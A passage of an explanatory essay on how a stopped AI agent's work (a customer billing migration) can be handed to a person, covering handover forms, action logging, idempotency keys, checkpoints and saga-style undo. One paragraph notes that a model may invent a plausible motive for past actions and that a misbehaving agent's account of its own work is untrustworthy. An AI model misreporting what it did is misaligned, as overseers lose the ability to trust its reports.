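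PRAWNS relies on a trained controller to interpret it, so it would be a bad model for a report to somebody who has never seen the billing migration. I-PASS fits better. Illness severity, which doctors give as "stable", "watcher" or "unstable", would become a first line such as "safe to leave until 02:00". The action list would contain the remaining emails and moves, and the contingency plan would cover what to do if the old system still shows customer 121 as active. Neither medical form has an obvious place for side effects, because a hospital keeps the treatments a patient has had in a separate record. An agent's report would need a field for them.

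### The I-PASS trials

I-PASS also has the best evidence of the three. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) covered 10,740 admissions at nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada, before and after junior doctors began using I-PASS. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, a drop of 23%. Errors that harmed a patient (preventable adverse events) fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Handing over one patient aloud took 2.4 minutes before the change and 2.5 minutes after, so the improvement did not depend on longer conversations.

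The rate of unpreventable harm hardly changed, from 3.0 to 2.8 events per 100 admissions. This makes it less likely that the patients were healthier in the second period or the researchers less thorough, because either should have lowered this rate too. But the study had no comparison hospitals that carried on as before, so other changes over the same months may account for some of the difference. The fall in errors was statistically significant at only six of the nine hospitals.

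The hospitals introduced the form as part of a larger programme. Doctors attended a two-hour workshop, practised handovers in role play and took a computer course. Senior doctors learned to observe handovers and give feedback, and a publicity campaign used posters and a logo to remind staff of the subject. The whole programme probably reduced errors, but the trial can't show how much the five headings would have achieved alone, which matters to anyone who copies only the headings into an agent's instructions.

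Later studies found broadly similar results. Starmer and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the I-PASS Handoff Program in Diverse Clinical Environments*, followed 32 hospitals, many of them treating adults. The share of written handovers with all five elements rose from 10% to 74%, and reported harm connected with handovers fell by 47%. The harm figure comes from doctors' own reports, which are weaker evidence than the first trial's systematic search for errors. This study, too, only compared results before and after the program was introduced.

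Parent and colleagues (2018) used a stronger design in *Effect of Standardized Handoff Curriculum on Improved Clinician Preparedness in the Intensive Care Unit*. Eight intensive care units switched to a version of I-PASS in random order, and units that had not yet switched served as a comparison. After the switch, clinicians were less likely to say that a poor handover had left them unprepared for a shift. Patients did not leave intensive care any sooner or spend less time on a ventilator. Those outcomes depend on many things besides handovers, so this result neither contradicts nor confirms the first trial's finding that errors fell.

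### For and against a fixed form

The case for a fixed form is that people forget things. *Patient Safety and Quality* describes an experiment by Pothier and colleagues in which nurses handed over 12 fictional patients five times in succession. When the nurses only talked, 0% to 26% of the information survived, and some of what reached the end was false. When they also took notes, 31% to 58% survived. When they talked and passed on a printed sheet of patient details, 96% to 100% survived. This was an easy test of the sheet because the details did not change between handovers. A real patient's condition does change, so a sheet can pass on outdated facts. Another study in the same handbook found errors in 67% of the written sheets that doctors used for handovers.

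The main danger of a form is that people treat it as complete, as happened at Buncefield. The supervisors filled in the fields they had, but those fields left out two of the three pipelines. In *Handover tools and techniques for high-risk industries*, an article about Clark's review, Doyle (2019) raises the related problem that a rigid form can keep out unusual information. The fact about Piper Alpha's safety valve could have been lost this way too. On a form with the line "state of pump A", the outgoing operator could have correctly written "overhaul not started" and left out the valve.

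Forms also lead people to report things that nobody needs. Wilkinson and Lardner warn that unnecessary information devalues a handover system, presumably because readers learn to skim. An agent makes this worse because it can fill 40 fields with fluent text in seconds, while a tired supervisor would resent the work. It may also write something plausible in a field that should be empty. The form should offer "none" and "not checked" as separate answers, so that the person taking over can tell whether the agent found no other active subscriptions or didn't look for any.

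A checklist based on NASA's Mars rover missions, which Wilkinson and Lardner reproduce, recommends a sensible compromise, with specific questions for the things that always matter and some blank fields for unusual events. It also recommends that workers help to write the form and try it out, and that they record problems, hypotheses and intentions as well as events. For agents' handoff reports, the people to consult are those who have had to take over, because they will know which fields they never read and what they had to look up.

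### Questions and read-back

A form carries information only one way. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, recommends that handovers be two-way, with both people jointly responsible, and that they combine speech and writing. One reason is that the incoming worker can spot what her predecessor missed. *Patient Safety and Quality* gives the example of a nurse who sees no record of pain relief and asks about it. The outgoing nurse realises she gave morphine and forgot to write it down, and the question prevents an overdose. At mission control, 8 of the 75 questions that observers recorded in 16 handovers were attempts to find errors, such as "Do you know that for sure?"

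Parke, Hobbs and Kanki tested how much conversation adds to written notes in *Passing the Baton*. They asked 50 people to replace worn nuts and washers on sets of bolts, a task meant to imitate aircraft maintenance. Each person worked for ten minutes, spent five preparing a handover, and left the job for the next person. With written notes alone, an average of 6.2 of the 8 bolts ended up wrong. When the two people could also talk face to face, the average was 3.5. It was 4.8 when they could leave no message and the newcomer had to go by how the parts lay on the bench.

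The last result does not show that notes do harm, because the difference between notes alone and no message was too small to be statistically reliable. The researchers also counted errors only on bolts that somebody had worked on, so people who got less done had fewer chances to make a mistake. But the notes clearly did not help much, even though people who could only write wrote far more than people who could also speak.

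The experiment is weaker evidence that questions help than it first appears. Notes with a video recording led to 3.6 faulty bolts and notes with an audio recording to 4.0. Neither result was reliably worse than the one for live conversation, even though listeners cannot ask a recording questions. The researchers think tone and gesture explain the benefit, but people may also be able to say more in five minutes than they can write. Neither explanation would apply to an agent, which has no gestures and does not run short of time to write. The people handing over asked only one question each on average, so they rarely checked that their listener had understood. Training might have made the live conversations more effective.

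The most direct such check is read-back, in which the receiver repeats what she has heard and the sender corrects any mistakes. In the nursing handbook's example, a laboratory technician phones with a result for Mr Green, and the nurse asks whether he means Mrs White. She then repeats the right name and potassium level, and he confirms them. This works well for a name or a number, where any mistake is obvious, but a person can repeat a sentence without knowing what it implies. The last step of I-PASS, synthesis by receiver, is harder to do by rote because the receiver has to summarise the case in her own words and say what she will do.

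The drivers who found read-back frustrating in Clark and colleagues' simulator had little to learn from it, because they already knew the road. Wilkinson and Lardner's list of the riskiest handovers includes those to an inexperienced person, during a disturbance and in the middle of maintenance. A handoff from a stopped agent often meets all three conditions, so a minute spent on the successor's summary is easier to justify. She might write, "I'll check customer 121 in the old system, cancel it if it's active, then restart the job." Anyone who knew the task could notice if she left out the middle step.

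### Accepting responsibility

A handover transfers responsibility as well as information. In the control rooms that Patterson and colleagues studied, anyone could see who was in charge because that person sat in the chair or had headphones plugged into the audio system. An ambulance dispatcher said that plugging in before the other person had handed over was "almost insulting" because it signalled taking over. The outgoing worker remained responsible until the update was complete.

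In hospitals, it is harder to see who is responsible for a patient. *Patient Safety and Quality* cites a study in which only 23% of doctors could correctly name the nurse responsible for their patient, and only 42% of nurses could name the doctor. Patterson and colleagues suggest that nurses pass on an object, such as a phone or a card, as they hand over each patient.

An agent's harness can easily show who accepted a task and when, such as "J. Osei accepted at 17:25". Deciding who is responsible before then is harder. A stopped agent cannot stay responsible until someone takes over, as an outgoing worker does, so a company would have to name a person in advance, perhaps whoever started the agent, to be responsible from the time it stops, say 16:40, until somebody else accepts. If the successor declines the task, perhaps because she has no access to the old billing system, it should stay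 with the named person instead of returning to a queue.

### What a stopped agent can still offer

A nurse who has gone home can sometimes still answer questions by phone. In mission control, the two shifts overlapped by an hour, and the outgoing controller stayed to correct his replacement's misunderstandings. Whether an agent can still answer questions or correct misunderstandings depends on how it stopped.

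If the agent reached its step limit, lacked a permission or stopped because a person told it to, the harness usually still has the transcript. It can load the transcript back into the model so the successor can ask questions. She might ask whether the agent checked the old system after the cancellation for customer 121 timed out, and the model could find the relevant passage in seconds. The model could also compare her summary of the work with the transcript and point out a missing step. Meanwhile, the harness should block any tool that can make changes, so that a question about the nightly job cannot lead the agent to restart it.

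A model asked why it did something answers from the text of the transcript, and it may give a reasonable motive that played no part at the time. Questions of fact are safer, especially if the model has to cite the log entry that supports each answer. Its answers also can't cover events after 16:40 unless it can still read the systems. If somebody stopped the agent because it was misbehaving, the successor should not rely on its account of its own work.

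If the model's provider is down but the transcript is safe, another model or a colleague can search it, but they can find only what is in it. If the harness has crashed, there may be no transcript and nobody to hear a read-back. The agent may not have had time to write a report. The successor then has only the billing systems and whatever the harness had already saved. If the last saved entry was for customer 90, she would have to compare the two systems herself to work out what happened to the next 31.

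## Recording completed actions so the record survives a sudden stop

An agent that writes its handoff report only when it stops will leave no report if the model's provider goes down, the machine loses power or somebody kills the harness, because it gets no further steps in which to write one. Periodic summaries help only partly, because the successor still has to reconstruct whatever happened after the last one. If the billing harness had saved every action as it happened, the successor would have only one doubtful action to check, the cancellation for number 121.

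The harness should keep this record because every tool call passes through it, so it can log each call even if the model fails to. A program can then compile the list of completed actions from the log, even if the agent never runs again.

### Saving each action before sending it

For every action that changes something outside the agent, the harness should take four steps in this order:

1. Save the intended action in the action log, with a unique identifier.
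2. Send the request to the other system, with the identifier attached.
3. Save the receipt.
4. Mark the action complete.

A receipt is evidence from the affected system that the action took effect, such as the number the new billing system assigns to a new subscription. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same standard when one model takes over from another, counting a payment as made only if a receipt supports it. "Save" means writing to storage that survives a crash, preferably on a different machine so that the successor can read the log while the agent's machine is down.

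| Where the harness stops | What the log contains | What the successor can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | Nothing | The request never went out |
| Between steps 1 and 2 | The intended action | The request may or may not have gone out |
| Between steps 2 and 3 | The intended action | The request may or may not have gone out |
| Between steps 3 and 4 | The intended action and a receipt | The action took effect, and only the final mark is missing |
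| After step 4 | The intended action, a receipt and the final mark | The action took effect |

The first row holds only if the harness sends each action only after logging it. If it logged actions after sending them, an empty log could also mean that an action took effect but the crash came before the harness recorded it.

The log looks the same whether the agent stopped just before sending an action or just after, even though in the second case a customer may have lost a subscription. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, describes a harness that reduces this ambiguity by marking each action "in flight" immediately before sending it. If an intended action lacks the mark, it was never sent. An action with the mark but no receipt may or may not have taken effect, and better logging by the agent can't settle which, because only the other system has that information.

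Xu crashed this harness at chosen points, restarted it and compared its log with a separate record of what had really changed. In 200 trials in which a request was repeated after a crash, the full version never repeated an action. Simpler versions, which kept no lasting record of individual actions and had no protection against repeats, did so 117 times. Xu then kept the log but switched off the step that queries the other system after a crash. No action happened twice, but in all 100 trials where the crash came just after an action took effect, the harness could not establish from the log alone that it had. A version without the log also caused no repeats in 300 trials, probably because the other system could recognise a repeated request. In these trials, the restarted program took over rather than a person, and the other system was a small test database.

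The safeguards slowed the full version to about one-seventh of the speed of a version with none. But Xu replayed saved model outputs instead of calling a model, so the comparison covers only the actions themselves. The safeguards would add little to the running time of an agent that waits several seconds for its model before every call. The full version also did not mark an action complete without saved evidence, so when Xu caused evidence writes to fail, 75 of 100 trials ended unresolved. This leaves the successor more to check, but that is better than a wrong log.

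### Why number 121 is neither done nor failed

The harness was still running when the cancellation for number 121 timed out, so its log contains the intended cancellation, the time it went out and the timeout, but no receipt. The request may never have reached the old billing system, it may have worked but the reply was lost, or it may still be waiting in a queue. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* treats this uncertainty as an everyday problem for any two computers on a network. When a connection breaks midway, the sender can't tell whether it is safe to try again.

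When the agent can't tell whether the cancellation went through, the only safe entry is "unknown". If it records "done" but the cancellation never happened, the successor restarts the billing job and the customer pays twice. If it records "failed" but the cancellation worked, a successor who is unwinding the migration believes the customer still has the old subscription, cancels the new one and leaves the customer with no subscription.

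Some error messages also leave it unclear whether an action took effect. A server that returns HTTP 500, the code for an internal error, may have failed before or just after making the change. The log should record such an action as "failed" only if the reply rules out any effect, as when the server rejects a request because a field is missing.

An agent that doesn't know whether a request took effect can check before retrying, but the check can miss a request that is still in progress. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested this in a simulation of six services, including billing and email, in which requests went wrong in a dozen ways. When a request took effect but its reply was lost, the six strongest of nine models almost always checked before retrying, and caused a duplicate in 0.5% of episodes. When the request was still in progress and took effect 90 seconds later, the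 same models caused a duplicate in 56% of episodes, because they checked too early, found nothing, and sent the request again.

Li proves that checking alone can't solve this. A request that got lost and a request that will take effect in an hour look the same until the hour is up. An agent that always finishes the job must at some point stop waiting and try again, and if the original takes effect after that, both go through. Checking is reliable only if the other system has a known limit on how late a request can take effect. The earliest safe time to look is then:

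time of the timeout + longest possible delay + read lag

Read lag is how long a change can take to appear in query results. Suppose the old billing system drops any request it has not carried out within 10 minutes of the timeout, and has a read lag of up to 2 minutes. If a request times out at 16:38, the successor can trust the results of a search she runs at 16:50 or later.

Few services publish such a limit. Li also simulated delays of 40 seconds to 2 hours, and waiting an hour still left duplicates in 16% of episodes. Because the delays were simulated, that figure is weak evidence about real billing systems. A person who arrives at 17:25 is still less likely to create a duplicate than an agent that retries within a minute, because most late requests will have landed by then. She needs to know when the request was sent to judge whether it is likely to have landed.

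So she looks up customer 121 in the old system. If the subscription is cancelled, she should check when that happened and who asked for it, in case a colleague did it for another reason. If it is still active and she is finishing the migration, she can cancel it, and it does no harm if the agent's original request arrives later. If she is unwinding the migration, she cancels the new subscription instead, and a late request could then cancel the old one too, leaving the customer with no subscription. In that case, she should check the customer again before she goes home.

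### Repeating a request safely

An idempotency key is a unique identifier sent with a request so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. If the system has already carried out a request with that key, it returns the earlier result instead of acting again. The identifier from step 1 can serve as the key.

If the old billing system accepts such keys, the successor can resend the cancellation for number 121 without knowing whether the first request went through, because the system will act on only one of them. Cancelling a subscription is fairly safe to repeat anyway, since there is usually nothing left to cancel the second time. Keys matter more for actions that create something. If the request to create the new subscription had timed out, repeating it without a key could have given the customer two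 subscriptions.

When Li changed the simulated services so that every such request could carry a key, the agents' duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents repeated a delayed request with its original key 432 times, and none of these repeats caused a duplicate. Duplicates occurred when the first attempt had no key or when the agent made up a new key for the second, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one. The harness has to save the key before sending the request so that a successor can find and reuse it.

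Keys also guard against a fault the agent can't notice, in which the network delivers one request twice and the agent receives the usual success reply. In Li's simulation, this fault led to duplicates in 74% of episodes under the ordinary rules and 7% when every request could carry a key. A receipt therefore proves only that an action happened at least once.

Each service sets its own rules for keys, and some keys expire too soon for a person who takes over an hour later. *Idempotent requests*, from the subscription billing company Chargebee, gives a window of 30 minutes in which its system recognises a repeated request. If the old billing system worked this way, the key for a request sent at 16:38 would expire at 17:08, and a successor who resent the request at 17:25 would have no protection against duplicating it. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the first version of its interface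 keeps keys for at least 24 hours, after which it may discard them and treat a repeat as a new request. A handoff report should give the expiry time of any key that the successor might need.

A repeated request must also match the original, because both companies' systems return an error if its contents differ from those first sent with its key. The log must therefore include the request itself. Even an exact repeat may leave the outcome unknown, because both systems save certain server errors and return the same error each time. Chargebee suggests sending the request with a new key in that case, but this removes the protection against performing the action twice, so the successor should check the subscription first. The second version of Stripe's interface tries to finish the failed work instead of returning the saved error. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025)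 is a draft of a common standard for sending keys, though Chargebee's documentation still uses the company's own header name.

If the key is computed from the contents of the request, nobody has to store it, but it can also match requests that the task needs. Two identical payments may be a mistake or two instalments, and a key computed from their contents can't distinguish the two cases. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) examines this kind of key using agents that write blocks of code containing several requests. In 143 cases where a block failed after some of its requests had taken effect, the agent tried to recover, and 30 of those attempts did harm that remained at the end. A key based on contents would have caught every harmful request in about half of the 30. In a separate count of 30 episodes, it would also have matched requests that the task needed. No key would have prevented some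 of the other harm, such as an order for the wrong product.

### Where the method comes from

The four steps are an adaptation of write-ahead logging, which databases have used since the 1970s. *ARIES*, by Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, a 1992 paper on database recovery, states the rule: the log records that describe a change must be on stable storage before the changed data may replace the old version there. Stable storage means storage that survives a system failure, and engineers usually improve it by keeping two copies on separate devices. After a crash, the database uses the log to undo transactions that had not finished and to redo changes that had not yet reached the disk. (A transaction is a group of changes that must either all happen or all not happen.)

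In *Jim Gray at IBM*, Lindsay credits the computer scientist Jim Gray with defining the method. Gray's own *Notes on data base operating systems* (1978) cites an IBM manual that briefly describes it. In *The Transaction Concept* (1981), Gray compares a log to the trail of crumbs that Hansel and Gretel left in the woods. The children could follow the trail back, and their parents could follow it forwards to find them, until a bird ate the crumbs. An agent's record can be lost in the same way if it exists only as text in its model's memory.

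Unlike an agent, a database owns the data it changes. ARIES numbers every log record, and each page of data carries the number of the last change made to it. After a crash, the recovery program compares the page's number with the log to tell whether a given change reached the page. The old billing system has no such number on customer 121's record. The nearest equivalent is an idempotency key, which works only if the other system stores it.

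A database can also restore its own pages, but it can't recall an email. Gray calls steps that can't be undone, such as dispensing cash, "real" actions. Gray's solution is to delay real actions until the transaction is certain to go ahead, and to number them so the system can discard duplicates. An agent can sometimes do the same. If ours had sent no emails until the last customer had moved, a successor who reversed the unfinished migration would have had no messages to correct, although customers would have heard about the change later. The agent could not have delayed the new subscriptions, because each one had to exist before it cancelled the old one. Once such an action has happened, the only remedy is a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets it.

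A model that runs the same task again may choose different actions, unlike a database, which gets the same data every time it replays its log. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes an untested design that logs every model output and tool response, so that software can replay a task without calling the model again.

Gray saw that the method would struggle with work that lasts for days and involves other organisations, such as a travel agent booking flights, hotels and cars. The airline treats its booking as final whatever happens at the hotel. For such work, he wanted a log that users could read to find out what had been done and what remained to do or undo. If all else failed, he wrote, the system might just send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this", which is a short form of an agent's handoff report.

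### What one entry should contain

Gray's database log records the time, the type of operation, the object it changed, the old value and the new value. An agent's log also needs a receipt and a status, because the change happens in somebody else's system, and the authority under which the agent acted. Here is a complete entry for number 121, if the old system keeps keys for 30 minutes:

| Field | Cancellation for customer 121 | How the successor uses it |
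|---|---|---|
| Identifier | MIG-121-CANCEL, also sent as the idempotency key, expires 17:08 | To repeat the request safely before the key expires |
| Time | Saved and sent 16:38:03, timed out 16:38:33 | To judge whether the request could still take effect |
| Target | Old billing system, subscription S-4417 | To look up the right record |
| Value before | Active, $40 a month, 10% discount, renews on the 14th | To restore the subscription if she unwinds the work |
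| Value after | Intended: cancelled. Observed: not checked | To compare with what she finds |
| Authority | Migration service account, under change request 88, approved by the head of finance | To find out who allowed the cancellation and whether she may repeat it |
| Receipt | None | To see that nothing confirms the cancellation |
| Status | Unknown | To know that she has to check |

The harness has to read the value before it sends the request, because the old system may not keep the price and discount of a cancelled subscription. This adds one call per action. The entry must record intended and observed results separately, or a reader could mistake an intended "cancelled" for a fact.

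The authority field should name the approval as well as the account, because a service account identifies only the software that acted. Permission can also lapse between the agent's attempt and the successor's. If finance withdrew its approval at 17:00, the successor should not repeat the cancellation, even though the agent had permission to try it.

These fields don't record why the agent acted. The reason is obvious for a cancellation in the middle of a migration, but less so for the paused billing job. The harness could require the model to give a one-line purpose with each call, such as "pause the job so that no customer pays twice", and save it in step 1 with the other fields, so that the reason is kept even if the model stops a second later.

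Gray mentions the old bookkeeping rule that an accountant never alters the books but adds a correcting entry. The same rule applies here. When the successor finds at 17:31 that the old subscription is cancelled, she should add that as a new entry, with the time and what she looked at, and leave "unknown" where it is. If it later turns out that a colleague restarted the billing job at 17:15, anyone investigating will need to know that nobody had settled number 121 by then.

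### Checkpoints and paused-run snapshots

Most software for building agents can save something when a run stops. A checkpoint is a copy of the program's state at a given point. A paused-run snapshot is a similar copy of a run that is waiting for a person, typically to approve a tool call. Both are meant to let software resume the work, and in documentation from 2026, developers are fairly open about what these copies leave out.

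How much of the record survives a crash depends on when the software is set to save. LangChain's *Durable execution* describes three modes for LangGraph, the company's framework for building agents. In "exit" mode, LangGraph saves only when the run finishes, fails with an error or pauses for a person, so a crash mid-run loses everything since the start. In "async" mode, it saves each step while the next one is running, with a small risk of losing the latest step in a crash. In "sync" mode, it saves each step before the next begins, though it may still repeat a step that was under way at the crash.

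When a stopped run resumes, LangGraph goes back to the start of the block of code that was running, not the exact line where it stopped, and reruns any task that began but did not finish. LangChain warns that the same thing happens after a pause for approval. Suppose a block of code emails a customer and then asks a manager to approve the next step. When the manager approves, the customer gets the email again, unless the developer has wrapped the sending in a task whose result LangGraph saves separately.

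LlamaIndex's *Writing durable workflows* describes a program that works through 100 items, up to eight at a time, and is killed after 60. With regular snapshots, the 60 finished items stay finished, but up to eight that were in progress run again. LlamaIndex calls this "wasted compute, not wrong output", which is true of its example, where the program only looks up information. If each item were an email, up to eight customers could get the same email twice. The developer also has to write the code that takes snapshots during the run. A single snapshot taken beforehand survives a planned restart but contains nothing that happened afterwards.

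Coding agents save files instead of positions in a program. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, captures the state of the code before each user prompt so the user can restore it. These checkpoints cover edits that Claude makes with its file-editing tools, but not files changed by shell commands, most edits by helper agents or, usually, changes that people make outside Claude Code. By default, the software deletes a session's file copies about 30 days after saving the last one. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* describes a similar limit in the company's kit for building other agents, where checkpoints track changes made with three file-editing tools. An agent that ran the billing migration through such a kit would have changed two billing systems and sent 115 emails without editing a file, so the checkpoints could not have reversed any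 of those actions.

A run that pauses for approval gives a person a better starting point. According to OpenAI's *Results and state*, it returns a list of the tool calls that need a decision and a snapshot to load once somebody has decided. There may be no final answer, since the run hasn't finished. The list is useful if the agent has paused to ask about the three customers who need legal approval, but it would not include the cancellation for number 121, which is not waiting for approval. According to OpenAI's reference pages, the list is empty if the run has stopped for some other reason. OpenAI recommends its more detailed records of individual tool calls for audits, and whoever takes over would need those too.

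The 2026 draft of AG-UI, a protocol that connects agents to user interfaces, sensibly forbids software from reporting a run as a success if the run stopped to ask a question. The software must also report what it is waiting for. This rule can't help with a crash, because crashed software reports nothing.

A snapshot that is good enough to restart the software can still be almost useless to the successor. For the billing migration, it might contain the model's conversation so far, the customers still to process and the line "121: cancel_old, pending". That is enough for the software to determine what to run next. But "pending" could mean that the request never went out or that it went out and got no answer, and a person might easily assume the first. The snapshot also might not contain the old price and discount, because the software doesn't need them to continue to customer 122. It would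 show that the billing job has to restart by 02:00 only if that had come up in the conversation.

Restarting from a snapshot can also repeat work the successor has already done. Suppose she cancels number 121 by hand, emails the customer and then tells the software to carry on with the rest. The snapshot still lists 121 as pending, so the software cancels it again and sends a second email. To prevent this, she has to record what she did in the action log, under the identifiers the agent had already assigned, and the harness has to check the log before repeating any action. Xu's harness checks the log this way for its own actions. If an action is logged as complete, a repeated request returns the earlier result and nothing is sent.

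## The information a human needs to undo an agent's work

Software can always roll back an agent's own memory by discarding the later part of the conversation, but the agent's effects on the outside world can be reversed only as far as each action allows. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on how agents carry out tasks, formalizes this distinction. A successor who wants to undo the billing migration has to know how far each of the agent's actions can be reversed.

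### Restoring, offsetting and neither

If she switches the paused billing job back on before 02:00, everything will be exactly as it was before the agent touched it.

She can only offset the new subscriptions. If she cancels the one the agent created for customer 60, the new system will still list a cancelled subscription in that customer's history, and she will have to refund any payment it has already taken.

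She can't reverse the emails at all. A correction is a second message, and the first is still in 115 inboxes.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever is undoing the change can already write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log may meet only the first condition.

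People can disagree about how to classify an effect. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which describes a system for agents that operate graphical interfaces, treats a mistaken notification as something a follow-up message can offset. Waghmare and Sufi count any content deliberately sent to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. A correction can fix a wrong date, but it can't help a customer who has already acted on it. A handoff report is more useful if it describes what a correction would fix than if it only labels the email "compensable" or "irreversible".

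### Sagas

The standard method for undoing long jobs comes from databases. A transaction that runs for hours holds resources and delays shorter ones. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting such a job into a sequence of smaller transactions, called a saga, so that other work can run between them. The database guarantees that either all the steps succeed or it runs compensating transactions to make up for the ones that did.

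Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992), in *ACTA*, set out the rules formally. The steps are T1 to Tn, and every step except the last has a compensating action, C1 to Cn−1. If the job fails after step Tk, the full sequence is:

T1, T2, …, Tk, Ck, …, C2, C1

The last step of a saga needs no compensating action because the saga is complete once that step succeeds. A compensating action reverses what its step accomplished, but it need not return the database to its state before the step.

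For one customer in the billing migration, T1 creates the new subscription, T2 cancels the old one and T3 sends the email. If the agent fails after T2, C2 reinstates the old subscription and then C1 cancels the new one. If C1 ran first, the customer would have no subscription until C2 finished, or permanently if C2 failed.

Sending the email last works for one customer, because a saga never has to undo its last step. But if the saga covers the whole migration of 200 customers, it has 115 irreversible emails in the middle. A human may also want to undo a finished job, for instance if someone discovers the new system's tax error a week later. An agent's report therefore needs undo information for every step, including the last.

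### When other people have built on the change

Other people can see and use the result of each step before the saga as a whole has succeeded, so somebody may have changed a record again by the time the successor tries to restore it. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small text files. An agent's edit came first, then a later edit by another writer, and then software tried to undo the agent's edit in one of three ways:

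- Putting back a saved copy of the whole file erased the later edit in all eight cases.
- Restoring the file only if nobody had changed it since left all eight cases for a person.
- Merging the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the later one in the four cases where the edits were in separate paragraphs. It left the other four, where both edits were on the same line, for a person.

They found the same problem in Git, the version-control program. The usual undo command removes the most recent commit (a saved set of changes). When a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, the command removed hers from the branch and left the agent's in place. The researchers chose these cases to probe particular weaknesses, so the results do not show how often such damage happens in real work.

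Suppose customer 43 logs in to the new billing system at 17:20 and upgrades her plan. If the successor then reverses the agent's change without checking the account, the customer loses the plan she just chose and goes back to the cheaper one. The successor can avoid this by reversing the change only if the account still matches what the agent left. Waghmare and Sufi got this to work in a small database, using a conditional update that restored the old value only if nobody had changed the row since.

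### When a compensating action fails

By definition, a saga that fails has to compensate for every step it completed, which assumes that every compensating action can succeed. In practice, the old billing system may reject a request to reinstate a subscription, or the request may time out, leaving it unclear whether the subscription was reinstated.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that logs an agent's tool calls and reverses them, latest first, if retries and alternatives fail. The published procedure stops at the first compensating action that fails and reports the error to the user. If it were reversing the changes to the 120 accounts and could not reinstate customer 60's subscription, it would leave the changes to the remaining 59 accounts in place, although none of those accounts depends on customer 60's. A person can do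 better by leaving customer 60 on the new subscription, noting the problem and going on to the next account.

RAC also treats a tool as having no side effects if RAC can't find an action that undoes the tool's effects. No action unsends an email, so RAC could treat the 115 emails as having no side effects. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier more safely treats an unrecognised action as irreversible.

### What to record for each effect

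Here is what the report should hold for customer 60, if the agent worked on a Monday and the old system lets the company reinstate a cancelled subscription for seven days:

| | Old subscription cancelled | New subscription created | Customer emailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier value | $25 a month, no discount, renews on the 3rd | No subscription | Customer had heard nothing |
| How to undo it | Reinstate it in the old system | Cancel it and refund any charge | Not possible, but a correction can follow |
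| Deadline | 12:52 next Monday | Before its first charge | None, but sooner is better |
| What depends on it | The email, which says the old subscription has ended | The cancellation of the old subscription, and any changes the customer has made in the new system | Whatever the customer has done since reading it |
| Who may authorise the undo | Head of finance | Head of finance | Head of customer service |

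The deadline needs a date and time because an effect can become irreversible even if nobody touches it. *POLAR* (2026), a system that checks an agent's proposed actions by searching for ways to reverse them, accounts for this in its scores. An exact inverse gets its full weight, and a compensating action gets that weight × (1 − loss), so a weight of 1 and a loss of 0.3 give a score of 0.7. An inverse that works only within some limit gets its full weight while the limit holds and zero afterwards. If the limit is a deadline, the score for the cancellation of customer 60's old subscription would drop to zero at 12:52 next Monday.

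The undo method has to work in the system concerned, and a familiar command may not. One database tool that Waghmare and Sufi tested made every change permanent before it replied, so the database's own rollback command could not undo the changes. They also typed text into web forms and closed the tab without saving. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and it restored nothing in a richer text editor in any of the three. They tested Safari differently, which may explain part of the difference, but "reopen the tab" is not a dependable instruction.

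Dependencies between steps determine the order in which to undo them. *SagaLLM* (2025), a framework for planning with several agents, records these dependencies in a graph and uses it to order the compensating actions. It also saves each step's inputs, outputs and context, so that compensation is still possible if the agent that took the step is no longer available.

The report needs to name whoever can authorise the undo, because an agent permitted to cancel a subscription may not be permitted to reinstate one. Waghmare and Sufi classify an effect as "hard to recover" if reversing it takes another person's help, even when the saved data are complete. If the head of finance is away until Thursday, the successor has three fewer days to act than the table shows.

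### Unwinding the 120 accounts

Suppose finance confirms at 17:30 that the new system calculates tax wrongly, and the successor gets approval to move everybody back. She should work in this order:

1. Leave the billing job paused and make sure the agent cannot resume.
2. Try the reversal on one of the five customers who got no email, and check that the old system brings back the right price, discount and renewal date.
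3. Compare the other accounts with what the agent left, and set aside any that somebody has changed since.
4. Take the rest one customer at a time, reinstating the old subscription and checking it before cancelling the new one.
5. Settle number 121.
6. Confirm that no customer has two active subscriptions or has lost one by mistake, then restart the billing job before 02:00.
7. Send a correction to the emailed customers who are back on the old system.

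The accounts don't depend on one another, so the successor needs to undo steps in reverse order only within each account. She can choose which account to do next by urgency, instead of working back from customer 120 to customer 1 as a saga would. She should start with customers due to be charged tonight, because the new system would charge them the wrong tax. Next are the customers with the earliest reinstatement deadlines, starting with customer 1.

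The correction emails also don't follow the saga's order. The agent's last step for each customer was sending the email, so strict reversal would mean sending the correction first. If the reinstatement then failed, the correction would be false.

At three minutes an account, the work takes six hours. If she starts at 17:45, she finishes at 23:45, with a little over two hours left for number 121, the accounts she set aside and the final check. If she can't start until 22:00, she will have done only about 60 accounts by 01:00. She can then stop between customers, make sure nobody has two active subscriptions and restart the job with the remaining customers still on the new system. She has until the following Monday to reinstate their old subscriptions, so she can continue in the morning.

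Even if all of this goes well, the company can't fully restore things to how they were on Monday morning, because of the emails. It can move the five unemailed customers back without mentioning it, unless they have logged in and noticed. The other 115 know about the move, and some will have acted on it, perhaps by saving a new card in the new system or telling their accounts department to expect a different invoice. A correction explains their current situation but doesn't reverse any of that. If the company fixes the tax error and tries again next month, these customers will hear about the same move for the third time.

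### How well software undoes an agent's work

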